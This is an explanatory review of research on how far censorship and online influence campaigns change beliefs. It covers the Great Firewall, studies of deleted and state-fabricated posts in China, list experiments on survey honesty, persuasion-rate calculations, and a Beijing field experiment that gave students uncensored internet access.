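# How far censorship and online influence campaigns shift beliefs

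## What is being measured, and in what units

Governments, political parties and covert operators use censorship and online influence campaigns to shape what a public knows, thinks and says. Censorship withholds information from people or punishes them for passing it on. An influence campaign is a coordinated effort, usually with a hidden sponsor, to change what people believe or talk about, with tools such as fake accounts, paid commentators and disguised advertising. Both are far older than the internet, but the internet has made them cheap to run across a whole country. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the yearly survey by the US organisation Freedom House, recorded a sixteenth consecutive year of decline in online freedom worldwide. China remained among the worst countries, and Iran cut most of its people off from the internet for about 88 days.

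Reports like this describe effort, such as sites blocked, posts removed and networks shut down. Effect is harder to measure because it is the difference between what people know, think or do and what the same people would have known, thought or done without the campaign. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers approximate it with comparison groups. They study different tools and report different outcomes in different units, so a 3% effect in one study may have little in common with a 3% effect in another.

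### Four tools

The simplest tool is removing information. A government blocks a foreign website or orders a domestic platform to delete posts, and readers who would have come across the material no longer do. In flooding, the actor leaves the unwelcome material up but posts so much distracting or favourable content that people are less likely to notice it.

Faking public support is called astroturfing. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the US senator Lloyd Bentsen, who reportedly received a heap of letters in 1985 opposing a planned rise in alcohol tax and remarked that a Texan can tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. In their account, the sponsor of such a campaign stays hidden and draws attention to the message's supposed public supporters. The message may be true, but the campaign often targets a second-order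 belief, meaning a person's belief about what other people believe. A voter may still like the alcohol tax but stop arguing for it after concluding from the letters that everyone else hates it.

Targeted persuasion is the form of influence most like ordinary argument. In *Persuasion*, a review of evidence from economics and neighbouring fields, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) define a persuasive communication as a message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, and they exclude payment and coercion. Microtargeting uses data about people to choose or write a different message for each person or small group, and a chatbot can also answer objections. Deleting a post is not persuasion by this definition, because it sends no message. Researchers who study blocking therefore have to observe what changes when information disappears or comes back.

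### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts (2014), in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, divided censorship by how it affects readers. Fear deters people by threatening punishment. Friction makes information take more time, money or patience to reach, through a slow page, a missing search result or a blocked site. Flooding makes the censor's preferred information so easy to come across that people take it in without looking for it. Roberts argues that friction and flooding do more than fear to control what spreads in China, partly because most people never notice them. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts told Henry Farrell that internet users are mostly impatient, so a slight difference in ease of access can greatly change what they read. Visible censorship signals that the government has something to hide, and can send readers looking for it.

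Censors still use fear, but on a narrower group. According to the summary of Roberts's later book in New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"*, friction and flooding are enough to deter the busy majority, while journalists and activists who would make the extra effort may face punishment. The two groups end up knowing different things, which makes it harder for them to act together.

The best-known instrument of friction is the Great Firewall, which blocks or slows access from inside China to selected foreign websites. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) describes it as a set of centrally managed filtering devices on the networks that link China to the rest of the world. The devices can interfere at three points when someone requests a page. When the browser looks up the site's address, they can send back a false one.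 If the request is unencrypted, they can inspect it and break the connection when it contains a banned name or keyword. Encryption hides the page but not the site's name, which is readable at the start of the connection and can also trigger a break. Hoang and Feamster tested 1.02 billion domain names over 20 months to September 2023 and found about 943,000 registered domains on the blocklist for unencrypted traffic and 55,000 on the one for encrypted traffic.

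The Firewall blocks foreign sites. On Chinese platforms, the companies delete content under official instruction. Freedom House's 2025 country report, *China*, notes that the internet regulator credited platforms with removing more than a million items in a single clean-up campaign.

A determined person can get round the Firewall cheaply, usually with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes traffic through a computer abroad. In *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, published by Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), Roberts attributes the low number of VPN users more to inconvenience than to fear of the law. Those who do use one tend to be 35 or younger, with a degree, good English and an interest in international politics. In its monthly report for June, the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) conceded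 that fewer people have got round the Firewall than many campaigners had hoped.

### Five things a campaign can change

After an explosion at a chemical plant, a resident may know that it happened and how many people died. She may believe, without being able to check, that officials had ignored warnings. Her attitude to the government, warm or cool, reflects much besides this event. What she posts online or tells an interviewer is public expression, while moving house, joining a protest or installing a VPN is behaviour.

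Knowledge, attitudes and behaviour can change separately because each depends on different things. A news blackout may keep a citizen from learning a death toll but leave her opinion of the government unchanged, since that opinion draws on years of wages, schools and dealings with local officials. If she does learn the toll, it is one bad fact added to the many things she already knows. Even if her attitude changes, she may not act, because protest is dangerous and she doesn't know whether her neighbours would join in. Researchers therefore recorded browsing, knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as separate outcomes when they gave Beijing students uncensored internet access.

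Behaviour can also change while beliefs stay the same. When Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, the government blocked its Hong Kong search site and slowed its other services, until Gmail answered only about a quarter of requests. According to Roberts, Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. By some accounts Google was already losing ground to the Chinese search engine Baidu, so throttling may explain only part of the fall. But most of the young Gmail users Roberts interviewed had switched to Chinese email providers, and many did not know that the government was behind the slowness.

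### Survey answers under surveillance

Most evidence about attitudes comes from surveys, and answering a survey is a form of public expression. Respondents in an autocracy cannot be sure who will read their answers, so those who distrust the leadership have reason to say they trust it. China, for example, has required real-name registration for internet services since at least 2012 and added a national digital identity system in 2025.

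How much fear distorts the results depends on the study. If it raises stated support by the same amount in two randomly formed groups, the difference between them does not change. But if people give the approved answer whatever they think, their answers will not show a change of mind, and the measured effect shrinks. And if the treatment itself makes people more or less afraid, the difference between groups reflects changes in honesty as well as in opinion.

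A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups and ask each person only how many items on a list apply to them. One group's list contains a few harmless items, and the other's adds the sensitive one. In an invented example, the short list averages 2.10 and the long one 2.87. The extra 0.77 can only come from the added item, so about 77% of people must hold the sensitive view. The method fails for a respondent to whom all or none of the items apply, because the count then reveals the answer. Variation in the harmless items also makes the estimate less precise.

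Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, ran this test on 1,602 internet users in China between April and June 2018. The basic list asked how many of these the respondent trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. One group's list also included "the central government". When asked directly, 90.4% said they trusted the central government; the list estimate was 76.7%, still a clear majority. The researchers take the gap of 13.7 percentage points as their estimate of overstatement. The gap was larger on a more sensitive question, about China's removal of the limit on presidential terms in March 2018. Among people who took a side, 59.6% openly supported the change, and the list estimate was 22.6 points lower.

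Other list experiments in China have found gaps of very different sizes. Nicholson and Huang cite a gap of 4 points in a face-to-face national survey from 2012–13, and gaps of 25 and 28 points in two online studies. The differences may reflect the samples, the years or the setting, so no single correction can turn a stated approval rating into a true one. Nervous respondents may also misreport the count in a list experiment.

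*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) studied fear of government surveillance through an online survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Before the political questions, one randomly chosen group read that the government might be able to see their online activity, another read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read only standard instructions. Respondents then said whether three sensitive actions were justified: taking part in protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A question about working more than 50 hours a week served as a check. Respondents could choose "prefer not to answer" for each question.

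In the control group, roughly three in ten people declined each sensitive question. The surveillance reminder raised that share by 3.3 percentage points on average and had no effect on the question about working hours. Most of the rise came from the protest question. The effect on the sanctions question was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the effect on the invasion question was borderline. The promise of privacy had no measurable effect. Karpa suggests that people may feel a loss of privacy more strongly than a gain, or that the wording was too mild. A simpler possibility is that respondents doubted the promise, because Karpa's team paid them through their phone numbers and Kazakhstan requires people to register SIM cards with an ID.

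The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who follow foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa interprets this as caution among people who know which topics are dangerous. But respondents without foreign sources already refused more often, which left less room for the reminder to increase their refusals, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The 3.3-point figure measures the effect of one extra reminder on people who already live under surveillance, and the total effect of surveillance could be much larger. It also counts only refusals to answer, so someone who gives the official answer out of fear is counted as candid. Refusals are also not spread evenly across opinions. Among people who gave a view on the invasion, about 37% of the control group called it justified, compared with about 40% of those who had read the reminder. A gap that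 small could be due to chance, but a pollster who dropped the refusals would report it as growing support.

### Effect units and how to convert them

Percentage points (pp) are the difference between two percentages, or between two scores on a 0 to 100 scale. A rise in support from 40% to 43% is 3 pp, and so is a rise in average warmth from 40 to 43. The rise in support requires at least three people in a hundred to switch sides, while the rise in warmth could come from everybody shifting slightly and nobody switching. To compare results from different scales, researchers often divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers in the group. If warmth scores have an SD of 25, a shift of 3 points is 0.12 SD.

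Another complication is that many people never see the message meant for them. For example, a campaign might send a video to a randomly chosen group, 60% of whom watch it. Support for the campaign's cause might then be 43% in that group and 40% in a control group that was not sent the video.

| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-to-treat effect: the average effect on everyone assigned to the message | 43 − 40 | 3 pp |
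| Complier effect: the effect on those who saw it because of the assignment | 3 ÷ 0.60 who watched | 5 pp |
| Persuasion rate: the share converted among those reached and not already convinced | 5 ÷ 0.60 not already in favour | 8.3% |

The example divides by 0.60 twice, once for the share of people who watched the video and once for the share of the control group that did not support the cause. The two shares are equal only by coincidence. Of 100,000 people assigned to the video, 60,000 watch it. About 36,000 of those did not already agree, and 3,000 of them change sides, which is 8.3% of the 36,000 and 3% of the 100,000. The calculation assumes that the video had no effect on people who didn't watch it and that nobody in the control group saw it.

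DellaVigna and Gentzkow write the persuasion rate, *f*, as

*f* = 100 × (*y*T − *y*C) ÷ (*e*T − *e*C) × 1 ÷ (1 − *y*0)

where *y* is the share of the treated or control group that does what the sender wants, *e* is the share that received the message, and *y*0 is the share that would have done it with no message at all. Researchers rarely observe *y*0, so they usually put the control group's figure in its place.

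Converting an effect to a persuasion rate can make a small effect look large. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's illustration, a mailing to encourage voting raises turnout by 1 pp. If only 10% of the target group received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. The conversion can also change which of two effects is larger. DellaVigna and Gentzkow recalculated an experiment in which a clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12. The extra catalogues raised the share who bought something by 2.8 pp among infrequent customers and 2.3 pp among frequent ones. But the persuasion rate was higher for frequent customers, 6.9% against 4.2%, because more of them would have bought something anyway.

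The persuasion rate measures how convincing a message is to people who receive it. The intent-to-treat effect is the better measure of how far a campaign moved a country, because it already accounts for everyone who scrolled past. In a 1998 trial in New Haven, Connecticut, door-to-door canvassers raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, an intent-to-treat effect of 2.4 percentage points. They reached only 27.9% of the people on their list, which gives a persuasion rate of 15.6%. The rate for postcards in the same trial was about 1%, which is a minimum because nobody knew how many recipients had read them.

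DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn against treating the persuasion rate as fixed, because it varies with the message, the sender and what the audience already thinks. Jun and Lee (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that the usual formula often overstates the true share of unconvinced people whom a message converts. This can happen when unconvinced people are more likely to see the message. If only 25% of the viewers in the video example had been in favour beforehand, 75% were open to conversion, and the rate is 5 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. All of these figures are net, so a 3 pp gain may be 5 pp of people won over minus 2 pp put off by the message.

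The kind of study behind a number matters as much as its unit. In a survey experiment, participants see a message inside a questionnaire and then give their views, so the result can show the message's effect on people who have just paid attention to it. Most controlled tests of persuasive chatbots are survey experiments. A field experiment randomises messages in people's ordinary surroundings, so it can show the effect that remains when people are distracted and free to ignore them. A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as a sudden block on a website, in place of random assignment. It can show the effect of real censorship on a whole population, provided that affected and unaffected people would otherwise have changed in the same way.

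## Records of what Chinese censors remove and what the state posts

The largest body of evidence on Chinese censorship consists of counts of deleted posts, planted comments and blocked websites. Three of the main studies, by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, use data from 2011 to 2014. Roberts also drew the distinction between fear, friction and flooding.

### Catching posts before the censors do

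The government can fine Chinese social media companies or shut them down if they fail to delete what it wants removed. When King, Pan and Roberts began the research for *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), company censors read posts by hand some hours after publication. Their software downloaded new posts from 1,382 Chinese sites during the first half of 2011, before censors reached them, and then repeatedly checked whether each post was still there. The researchers could easily tell a deletion from a broken server because the sites put up removal notices, some of which showed Jingjing and Chacha, the internet police's cartoon mascots.

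The researchers chose 85 topics that they expected to range from highly sensitive, such as the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, to harmless, such as a popular video game. They collected 3.7 million posts and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed about 13% of all posts. The researchers' expectations explained little of the censorship, as censors removed 24% of posts on the topics expected to be sensitive and 16% on those expected to be harmless.

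Removal rates depended much more on events. Online discussion comes in bursts, and the team traced each of 87 bursts to the event that set it off. They compared the removal rate during a burst with the rate on the same topic at other times. Some events had what they call collective action potential, meaning that they involved an offline protest or crowd, someone who had organised one before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. The removal rate rose by 27 percentage points on average during bursts about these events, but fell by 1 point during bursts about government policy and by 4 points during bursts about other news. Pornography and criticism of the censors did not fit the pattern, because censors removed a large share of both all the time.

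The researchers also compared posts for and against the government. Censors removed about 80% of posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in the city of Fuzhou over demolished housing, and about 10% of posts about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. In both groups, the rate was about the same whichever side the writer took. Censors left up a post saying that the officials of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi province, were shamelessly greedy and all kept mistresses. They deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the state's compensation for people who lose their homes.

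Besides calls to protest, the censors took down almost any post about an event that might bring people together, even when politics was not involved. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors deleted posts about the rush.

Many sites screen posts automatically and hold some back before anyone can see them, so software that collects published posts misses them. If the screening had caught the harshest criticism, the censors would have looked more tolerant than they were.

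### Submitting posts and running a forum

To get round this problem, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, wrote the posts themselves. Between April and July 2013 they submitted 1,200 original texts through two accounts on each of 100 sites, including 97 of the country's top blogging sites. They picked four current events with collective action potential:

- protests at the funeral of a Tibetan mother who had set herself on fire
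- a village's fight over farmland taken for a golf course
- a clash between Uyghur protesters and police in Xinjiang that killed 24 people
- the release of an album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment

For comparison they wrote about widely discussed government actions and scandals that had not drawn crowds.

In each round an account submitted two posts, one about a collective action event and one about a comparison topic. One post, chosen at random, supported the government and the other criticised it. The same assistants wrote every version, using the same keywords and between 100 and 200 characters, so that style or length could not explain a difference in removal.

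Writing about one of the four events raised a post's chance of being censored by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or criticised the government made no detectable difference on 11 of the 12 topics.

The researchers also opened a forum to learn how sites apply the rules. They bought a web address, rented server space in China, installed one of the country's most popular forum packages and asked the suppliers' support staff how to avoid trouble with the government. Nobody outside the team could use the site. The software did not screen posts automatically by default, but it offered many options for doing so. An owner could hold posts by keyword, by the user's internet address or record, or by time of day. The government cared about the result but let each site choose its method, which helps explain why researchers who had compared sites' keyword lists found no common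 logic in them.

Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some of the team's submissions for review. Sites held 40% of all submissions, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions never became public. Software chose which posts to hold by keyword, but the keywords were poor at identifying posts about collective action. If anything, the software held more posts in favour of the government than against it, partly because people who praise a campaign against corruption use the word "corruption". Human censors then reviewed the held posts, and their choices produced the pattern that the 2013 study had found.

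Criticism of the top leader was a harder test, and the researchers could only observe how censors handled it. In December 2013, President Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, prompting a burst of posts, some about censorship and the absence of elections. Among 82,280 posts, censors removed 18% of the critical ones, 14% of the supportive ones and 21% of those that simply described the visit, with overlapping margins of error.

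On the forum, the supplier's staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. King and colleagues used this ratio to estimate that companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, but it is one supplier's rule of thumb applied to a whole country. Their 2013 article also cites 20,000 to 50,000 state internet police and monitors, and slides for a talk they gave that year put the total number of government censors at about 200,000. These categories may overlap, so adding the figures could count some people twice.

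### Comments written by officials

The Chinese state writes social media posts as well as deleting them. Chinese internet users call the people who write these posts the "fifty-cent party", after a rumour that the government pays half a yuan per comment. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published the emails of the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in the southern province of Jiangxi. The emails included copies of comments that people had posted on instruction and sent to the office to claim credit. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 of these comments from 2,341 emails.

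The rumour that people are paid extra to write these comments looks wrong. More than 200 government bodies, including the district court and the tax and sports bureaus, wrote 99.3% of them, and the researchers found no sign that anyone earned extra for doing so.

Journalists and scholars had assumed that the commentators argued with the government's critics. To see where that impression came from, the team looked at 128 posts by people other users had accused of belonging to the fifty-cent party. They then sorted the leaked comments and two wider samples into the same categories, reading a few hundred posts by hand and using software to estimate each category's share of the rest.

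| Posts | Cheerleading | Praise or suggestions without argument | Factual reports | Argument | Taunting foreign countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people accused of being commentators | 5% | 22% | 8% | 36% | 29% |
| Leaked comments | 80% | 14% | small | near 0 | near 0 |
| All posts from the 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% | 0 |
| Suspected commentators in 100 counties across China | 64% | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |

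Cheerleading here means patriotic slogans, gratitude to revolutionary martyrs and good wishes for the nation. It is the largest category in every sample of posts by actual or suspected commentators. The 80% figure comes from comments that officials had chosen to report to their superiors, and cheerleading made up a smaller share of everything the commentators' accounts posted.

The claim that these posts are meant to distract people rests mostly on timing. Within hours of riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in the summer of 2013, the Zhanggong office reported hundreds of new comments on subjects such as local economic development. Another 3,500 followed a railway station bombing in Urumqi the next spring. But six of the eight largest bursts that the researchers label coincided with holidays, party meetings, an anniversary or a propaganda campaign. The largest, with more than 18,000 posts, came at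 the Qingming festival, when families tend graves. The researchers argue that officials fear protests on such dates, and Qingming has a history of them. Ordinary holiday propaganda would produce much the same bursts, however, and the emails do not show which explanation is right.

There is better evidence that the work followed orders from the top. Zhanggong's commentators opened about eight accounts in an average month, but 156 in February 2014, when Xi told officials to guide online opinion better.

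### How 448 million was calculated

King and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government posts about 448 million such comments a year. People often quote this figure without explaining that the researchers extrapolated it in four steps from one district to a country of 618 million internet users.

1. Zhanggong's commentators reported 30,215 comments over 365 days.
2. Many commentators probably do not appear in the emails. The team searched Weibo for accounts that had commented on or forwarded the district government's posts and had ten followers or fewer. They found 1,031, of which only 202 were in the leak, so they multiplied 30,215 by 1,031 ÷ 202 and got 154,216.
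3. They divided by the district's estimated number of internet users, which gives 0.531 comments per user, and applied that rate to Jiangxi. The province came out at 10.65 million comments.
4. They divided the 10.65 million by Jiangxi's internet users and applied the result to the whole of China.

In step three the researchers assumed that people in Jiangxi use the internet at the national rate, which implies about 20 million users. In step four they divided by 14.68 million users instead, which raised the rate from 0.531 to 0.7255 comments per user. Applying 0.531 to all internet users in China gives about 328 million comments instead of 448 million. The higher figure can still be right if Zhanggong, like its province, had fewer internet users than national averages suggest, because its rate per user would then be higher. The factor of five in step two matters more, and it depends on whether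 the accounts outside the leak belonged to commentators.

To check whether the suspected commentators were in fact commentators, the researchers privately messaged a sample of account owners and asked in friendly terms whether they had experience of guiding public opinion. Among those who replied, 59% of the suspected commentators across China said yes, compared with 57% of the known commentators from Zhanggong and 19% of ordinary users. Only 6.5% of the people they messaged replied, but the similar rates for suspected and known commentators are hard to explain if most of the suspects were not commentators.

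The 448 million comments are a small part of the traffic. The researchers estimate that a little over half went to government websites and the other 212 million joined about 80 billion posts on commercial platforms, or roughly one post in 380. The article's ratio of one in 178 is based on all 448 million.

The state's share of posts is higher on political subjects. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, then the leading microblogging site. They estimate that 600,000 government-linked accounts wrote 4% of the posts about politics and economics. Their estimate covers accounts affiliated with the government, whereas the 448 million figure covers only comments by people posing as ordinary citizens.

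### Disputes over what the censors want

The same Weibo data raise doubts about the idea that censors eliminate discussion of collective action. Qin and colleagues found more than 2.5 million posts about protests and another 382,000 about riots and violent clashes, which the studies by King's team suggest censors would remove. Censors may have deleted some of these posts later, because the company that supplied the data downloaded the most popular users' posts at least daily and censors can take a day to act. But it collected the least popular users' posts only once a week, by which time most deletions would already have happened.

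Both findings can be true, because a censor who removes most posts about a protest still leaves many online if enough people write about it. Qin's team could count only the posts available to download, so they could not calculate a removal rate from their data. They cite estimates of the removal rate on Weibo that range from 0.01% to 12% of posts.

In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) used government manuals and leaked documents from a social media company to study which users the company reported to the authorities. They found that the content of a post mattered less than people commonly think, and that the state concentrated on influential people outside the Party. Posts about a dissident or a strike often went unreported unless they spread widely, while widely shared ridicule of top leaders was reported. According to one manual, 305 users wrote two-thirds of the most heavily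 reposted messages in more than 30 online controversies in 2011 and 2012.

Reporting a user and deleting a post are separate decisions, so a company could follow a different rule for each. But if Gallagher and Miller are right, the freedom to criticise that King's team found belongs mainly to people with few followers. King's team tested what a post was about and which side it took. Their experiment could not have detected a rule based on a user's influence, because all its posts came from accounts the researchers had created for it.

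Gallagher and Miller also describe a case that involved little criticism and no protest. Neihan Duanzi was a site for jokes and videos whose fans had begun to meet offline and recognise one another by honking car horns in code. The government closed it in April 2018. Collective action potential explains the closure only if the term includes any large group that might organise one day.

### A provincial firewall in Henan

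All these studies treat censorship largely as a national system, even though local officials and companies run much of it. In August 2023, internet users in Henan, a province in central China, began reporting that they could not open sites that worked elsewhere in the country. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind A Wall*, found that Henan had built its own firewall, which inspects traffic leaving the province and blocks websites by name. According to Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025), the provincial system blocked 4.2 million domains between 26 December 2023 and 31 March 2025, while the national Great Firewall blocked 741,542. At its peak, Henan was blocking ten times as many domains as the Great Firewall.

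The 4.2 million figure counts every domain that Henan blocked at any point. Much of it comes from crude rules that block whole categories of address, such as everything ending in .org.uk or .com.au. These rules add vast numbers of British charities and Australian shops to the count, few of which anyone in Henan was trying to visit. In a poster, Wu and colleagues attribute the swings to the province repeatedly imposing and lifting such rules. The researchers also found that the provincial equipment was less sophisticated than the national firewall and that users could easily get past it by making changes on their own computers.

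Henan may be an exception in having its own provincial firewall. According to a summary of the study by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, tests from seven large cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, found a provincial firewall only in Zhengzhou, Henan's capital.

### Output without readers

What censors delete is reasonable evidence of what the government fears, but none of these counts include data on readers. Most deletions happen within 24 hours, and nobody recorded how many people had read a post by then, or whether those who missed it heard the same news from a friend.

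A great deal appears to get past the censors. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, found that posts and reposts between cities had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes from 2009 to 2017, despite strict censorship. The finding concerns the behaviour of people already aggrieved enough to march or strike, so it is weak evidence about what anyone else came to believe.

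The fabricated comments pose the same problem. King and colleagues say they cannot measure how distracting the comments are or how well the strategy works. They say cheerful posts about nothing in particular might leave readers feeling warmer towards the government, but they doubt that the effect is large and suggest testing it in an experiment.

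## Giving students an uncensored internet

In a field experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free software for getting round the Great Firewall. Free access alone changed little, because hardly anyone used it to read blocked news. But when the researchers also paid students a few dollars to look at a blocked newspaper, many kept reading it after the payments stopped, and their knowledge and political views shifted.

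### The four groups

According to Chen and Yang's 2018 draft of *The Impact of Media Censorship*, the researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates in November 2015. Of these, 1,490 attended one of China's top universities and 317 attended a slightly lower-ranked one, where political pressure made the researchers stop recruiting early. The invitation described a study of students' beliefs in an age of globalisation and did not mention the software, so it had no special appeal for people who wanted to get past the Firewall.

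The opening survey identified 331 students who already used such software, nearly all of them at the top university. The researchers followed these students as a benchmark and randomly split the other 1,476 into four groups:

- 185 carried on with the ordinary censored internet
- 328 received encouragement to read foreign news, but no means of reaching the blocked sites
- 313 received the software and no encouragement
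- 650 received both

The software normally cost US$25 a month, took less than a minute to install and then ran by default. The encouragement was a newsletter sent every two weeks from December 2015 to March 2016. For the first two months, it introduced blocked sites such as the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* and pointed out that foreign and Chinese outlets often report sensitive events differently. For the next two months, it carried quiz questions that students could answer in a couple of minutes by reading the front page of that edition. Each correct answer earned $2.50, up to a total of $10 over four rounds.

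The software's server logged about 1.5 billion clicks on foreign websites, and the researchers told students about the logging. The logs show how long a student spent on Google or Facebook but not what they read there, because those sites encrypt their traffic. There are no logs for students without the software. Everyone took the same long surveys at the start, after six months and at the end. About 24% of students had dropped out by the last survey, at similar rates in every group.

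### What students did with free access

Only 55% of the students who received the software without encouragement ever activated it. When the researchers used the same channels to give 100 students a free year of Youku, a Chinese video-streaming service, 86% activated it within a week, so the lower uptake of the software was not simply due to overlooked emails.

About 40% of the group became regular users of the software. They spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including 23 minutes on entertainment sites, 17 on Google's services, 9 on YouTube and about 11 seconds on the *New York Times*. Fewer than 5% of regular users looked at foreign news more than twice a week. Regular users did not read more of it over time, and they did not spend longer on foreign sites in weeks with more sensitive news.

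Encouragement raised the activation rate to 68%. Newsletters that only described foreign sites did not increase readership, but once the quizzes began, encouraged students who had activated the software averaged 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*. Over the following year, after the payments ended, the encouraged group read it for 3.4 minutes a week longer than the group with access alone. That gap counts students who never activated the software as reading for zero minutes, and among regular users it was 6.7 minutes. For comparison, paying subscribers in the United States spent about 12.9 minutes a week on the site.

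The encouraged students also read more when there was more to learn. Their reading time rose 157% above its average in the week of April 2016 when newspapers published the Panama Papers, leaked files on offshore wealth that implicated relatives of Chinese leaders. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) reports that around the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution they averaged 9 minutes on the *New York Times*, compared with about 2 minutes for students with access alone. Their time on Wikipedia grew from about 3 seconds a day to half a minute, perhaps because the news made them curious about earlier censored events. They did not take up a second foreign newspaper.

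The free subscriptions ran out just before the final survey, when the researchers offered to renew them for $4.50 a month. About 23% of the encouraged group paid, compared with fewer than 1% of the students who had never had the software. Including those who said they would buy a different tool, 52% of the encouraged group were likely to keep their access. Nearly 21% of the students given access without encouragement planned to keep it. They read almost no foreign news, so they presumably wanted Google, social media and entertainment.

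### Why they had not looked before

Most of the evidence is against fear of punishment as the explanation for the students' lack of interest. A frightened student would be unlikely to visit a banned newspaper for $2.50. The students knew that the server was logging them, yet about 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the software to look at pornography. At the start of the study, Chen and Yang also ran a list experiment, which hides individual answers. It estimated that 69.7% of students did not completely trust the central government, and 68.9% said the same when asked directly. Nicholson and Huang's list experiment on Chinese internet users in general found a gap of almost 14 points between the two methods, so these students seem to have been unusually candid, at least with these researchers.

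Ignorance of censorship does not explain it either, since fewer than 1% of students were unaware that China censors the internet. They seem to have underestimated how much they were missing. The surveys asked students how much more they would learn from foreign coverage of a story they had already read in a Chinese outlet. At the start, students who already used circumvention tools gave higher answers than the rest. By the end, the encouraged students had raised their answers, while the students without access had not.

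The researchers model this as a gambler facing a slot machine of unknown quality. Someone who starts out expecting too little never plays, and so never learns what the machine pays. The quizzes paid students to read the newspaper a few times. The model fits the data, but so do other explanations. Reading a newspaper may be a habit that takes a few weeks to form, the students may have been putting off a small chore, or they may have felt they owed something to the people paying them. Chen and Yang accept that their experiment cannot fully separate these explanations.

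They go further and conclude that the regime fosters the low demand. Yang, who grew up in China, told the American Economic Association that a generation raised on a blocked internet may have little appetite for foreign information. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every student had grown up behind the Firewall. Plenty of students in uncensored countries also ignore foreign newspapers, and without comparing the two groups, nobody can tell how much of the indifference in Beijing is due to censorship.

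### Changes in knowledge, opinions and plans

The researchers combined the final survey's questions into a few indexes. The table shows the average difference, in standard deviations, between everyone assigned to each group and the control group. Students who used circumvention tools before the study typically have higher scores.

| Group | Knowledge | Economic beliefs | Political attitudes | Behaviour and plans |
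|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement without access | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Access alone | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Access and encouragement | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.33 |

Chance could explain every figure in the first two rows, although the effects of access alone on attitudes and behaviour are borderline. The top row is also some evidence against the suspicion that students were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Students who received the newsletters but could not open the sites had the same hints about the researchers' interests, but their answers barely changed.

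On a quiz about seven recent events that Chinese media had not covered, the encouraged group got 0.9 more answers right. They did no better on events that Chinese media had covered, so they had not simply started following the news more closely. They were 42% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014, and 14% more likely to have heard of foreign protests, such as the Arab Spring. Almost nobody claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had made up.

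The economic questions offered up to $3 for an accurate forecast. Encouraged students predicted that China's economy would grow by 5.92% in 2017, which was 0.9 percentage points below the other students' forecast and also below the government's 6.5% target. They expected the Shanghai stock index to end the year at 3,046, while the other students' average works out at about 3,364. It ended at 3,307, so the students who had read more foreign news made the worse forecast. They were also more optimistic about American growth, which made that forecast less accurate too. Reading blocked news changed their expectations without making them more accurate, and the researchers warn that students who become more like the existing users may not get closer to the facts.

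Trust in the central government fell by 21%, or 1.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That implies a score of about 7.4 among students who had not read the blocked news and 5.8 among those who had, still above the midpoint. Ratings of the government's economic and political performance fell by about 1.3 points each, but satisfaction with its diplomacy did not change. Encouraged students were also more likely to think China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change.

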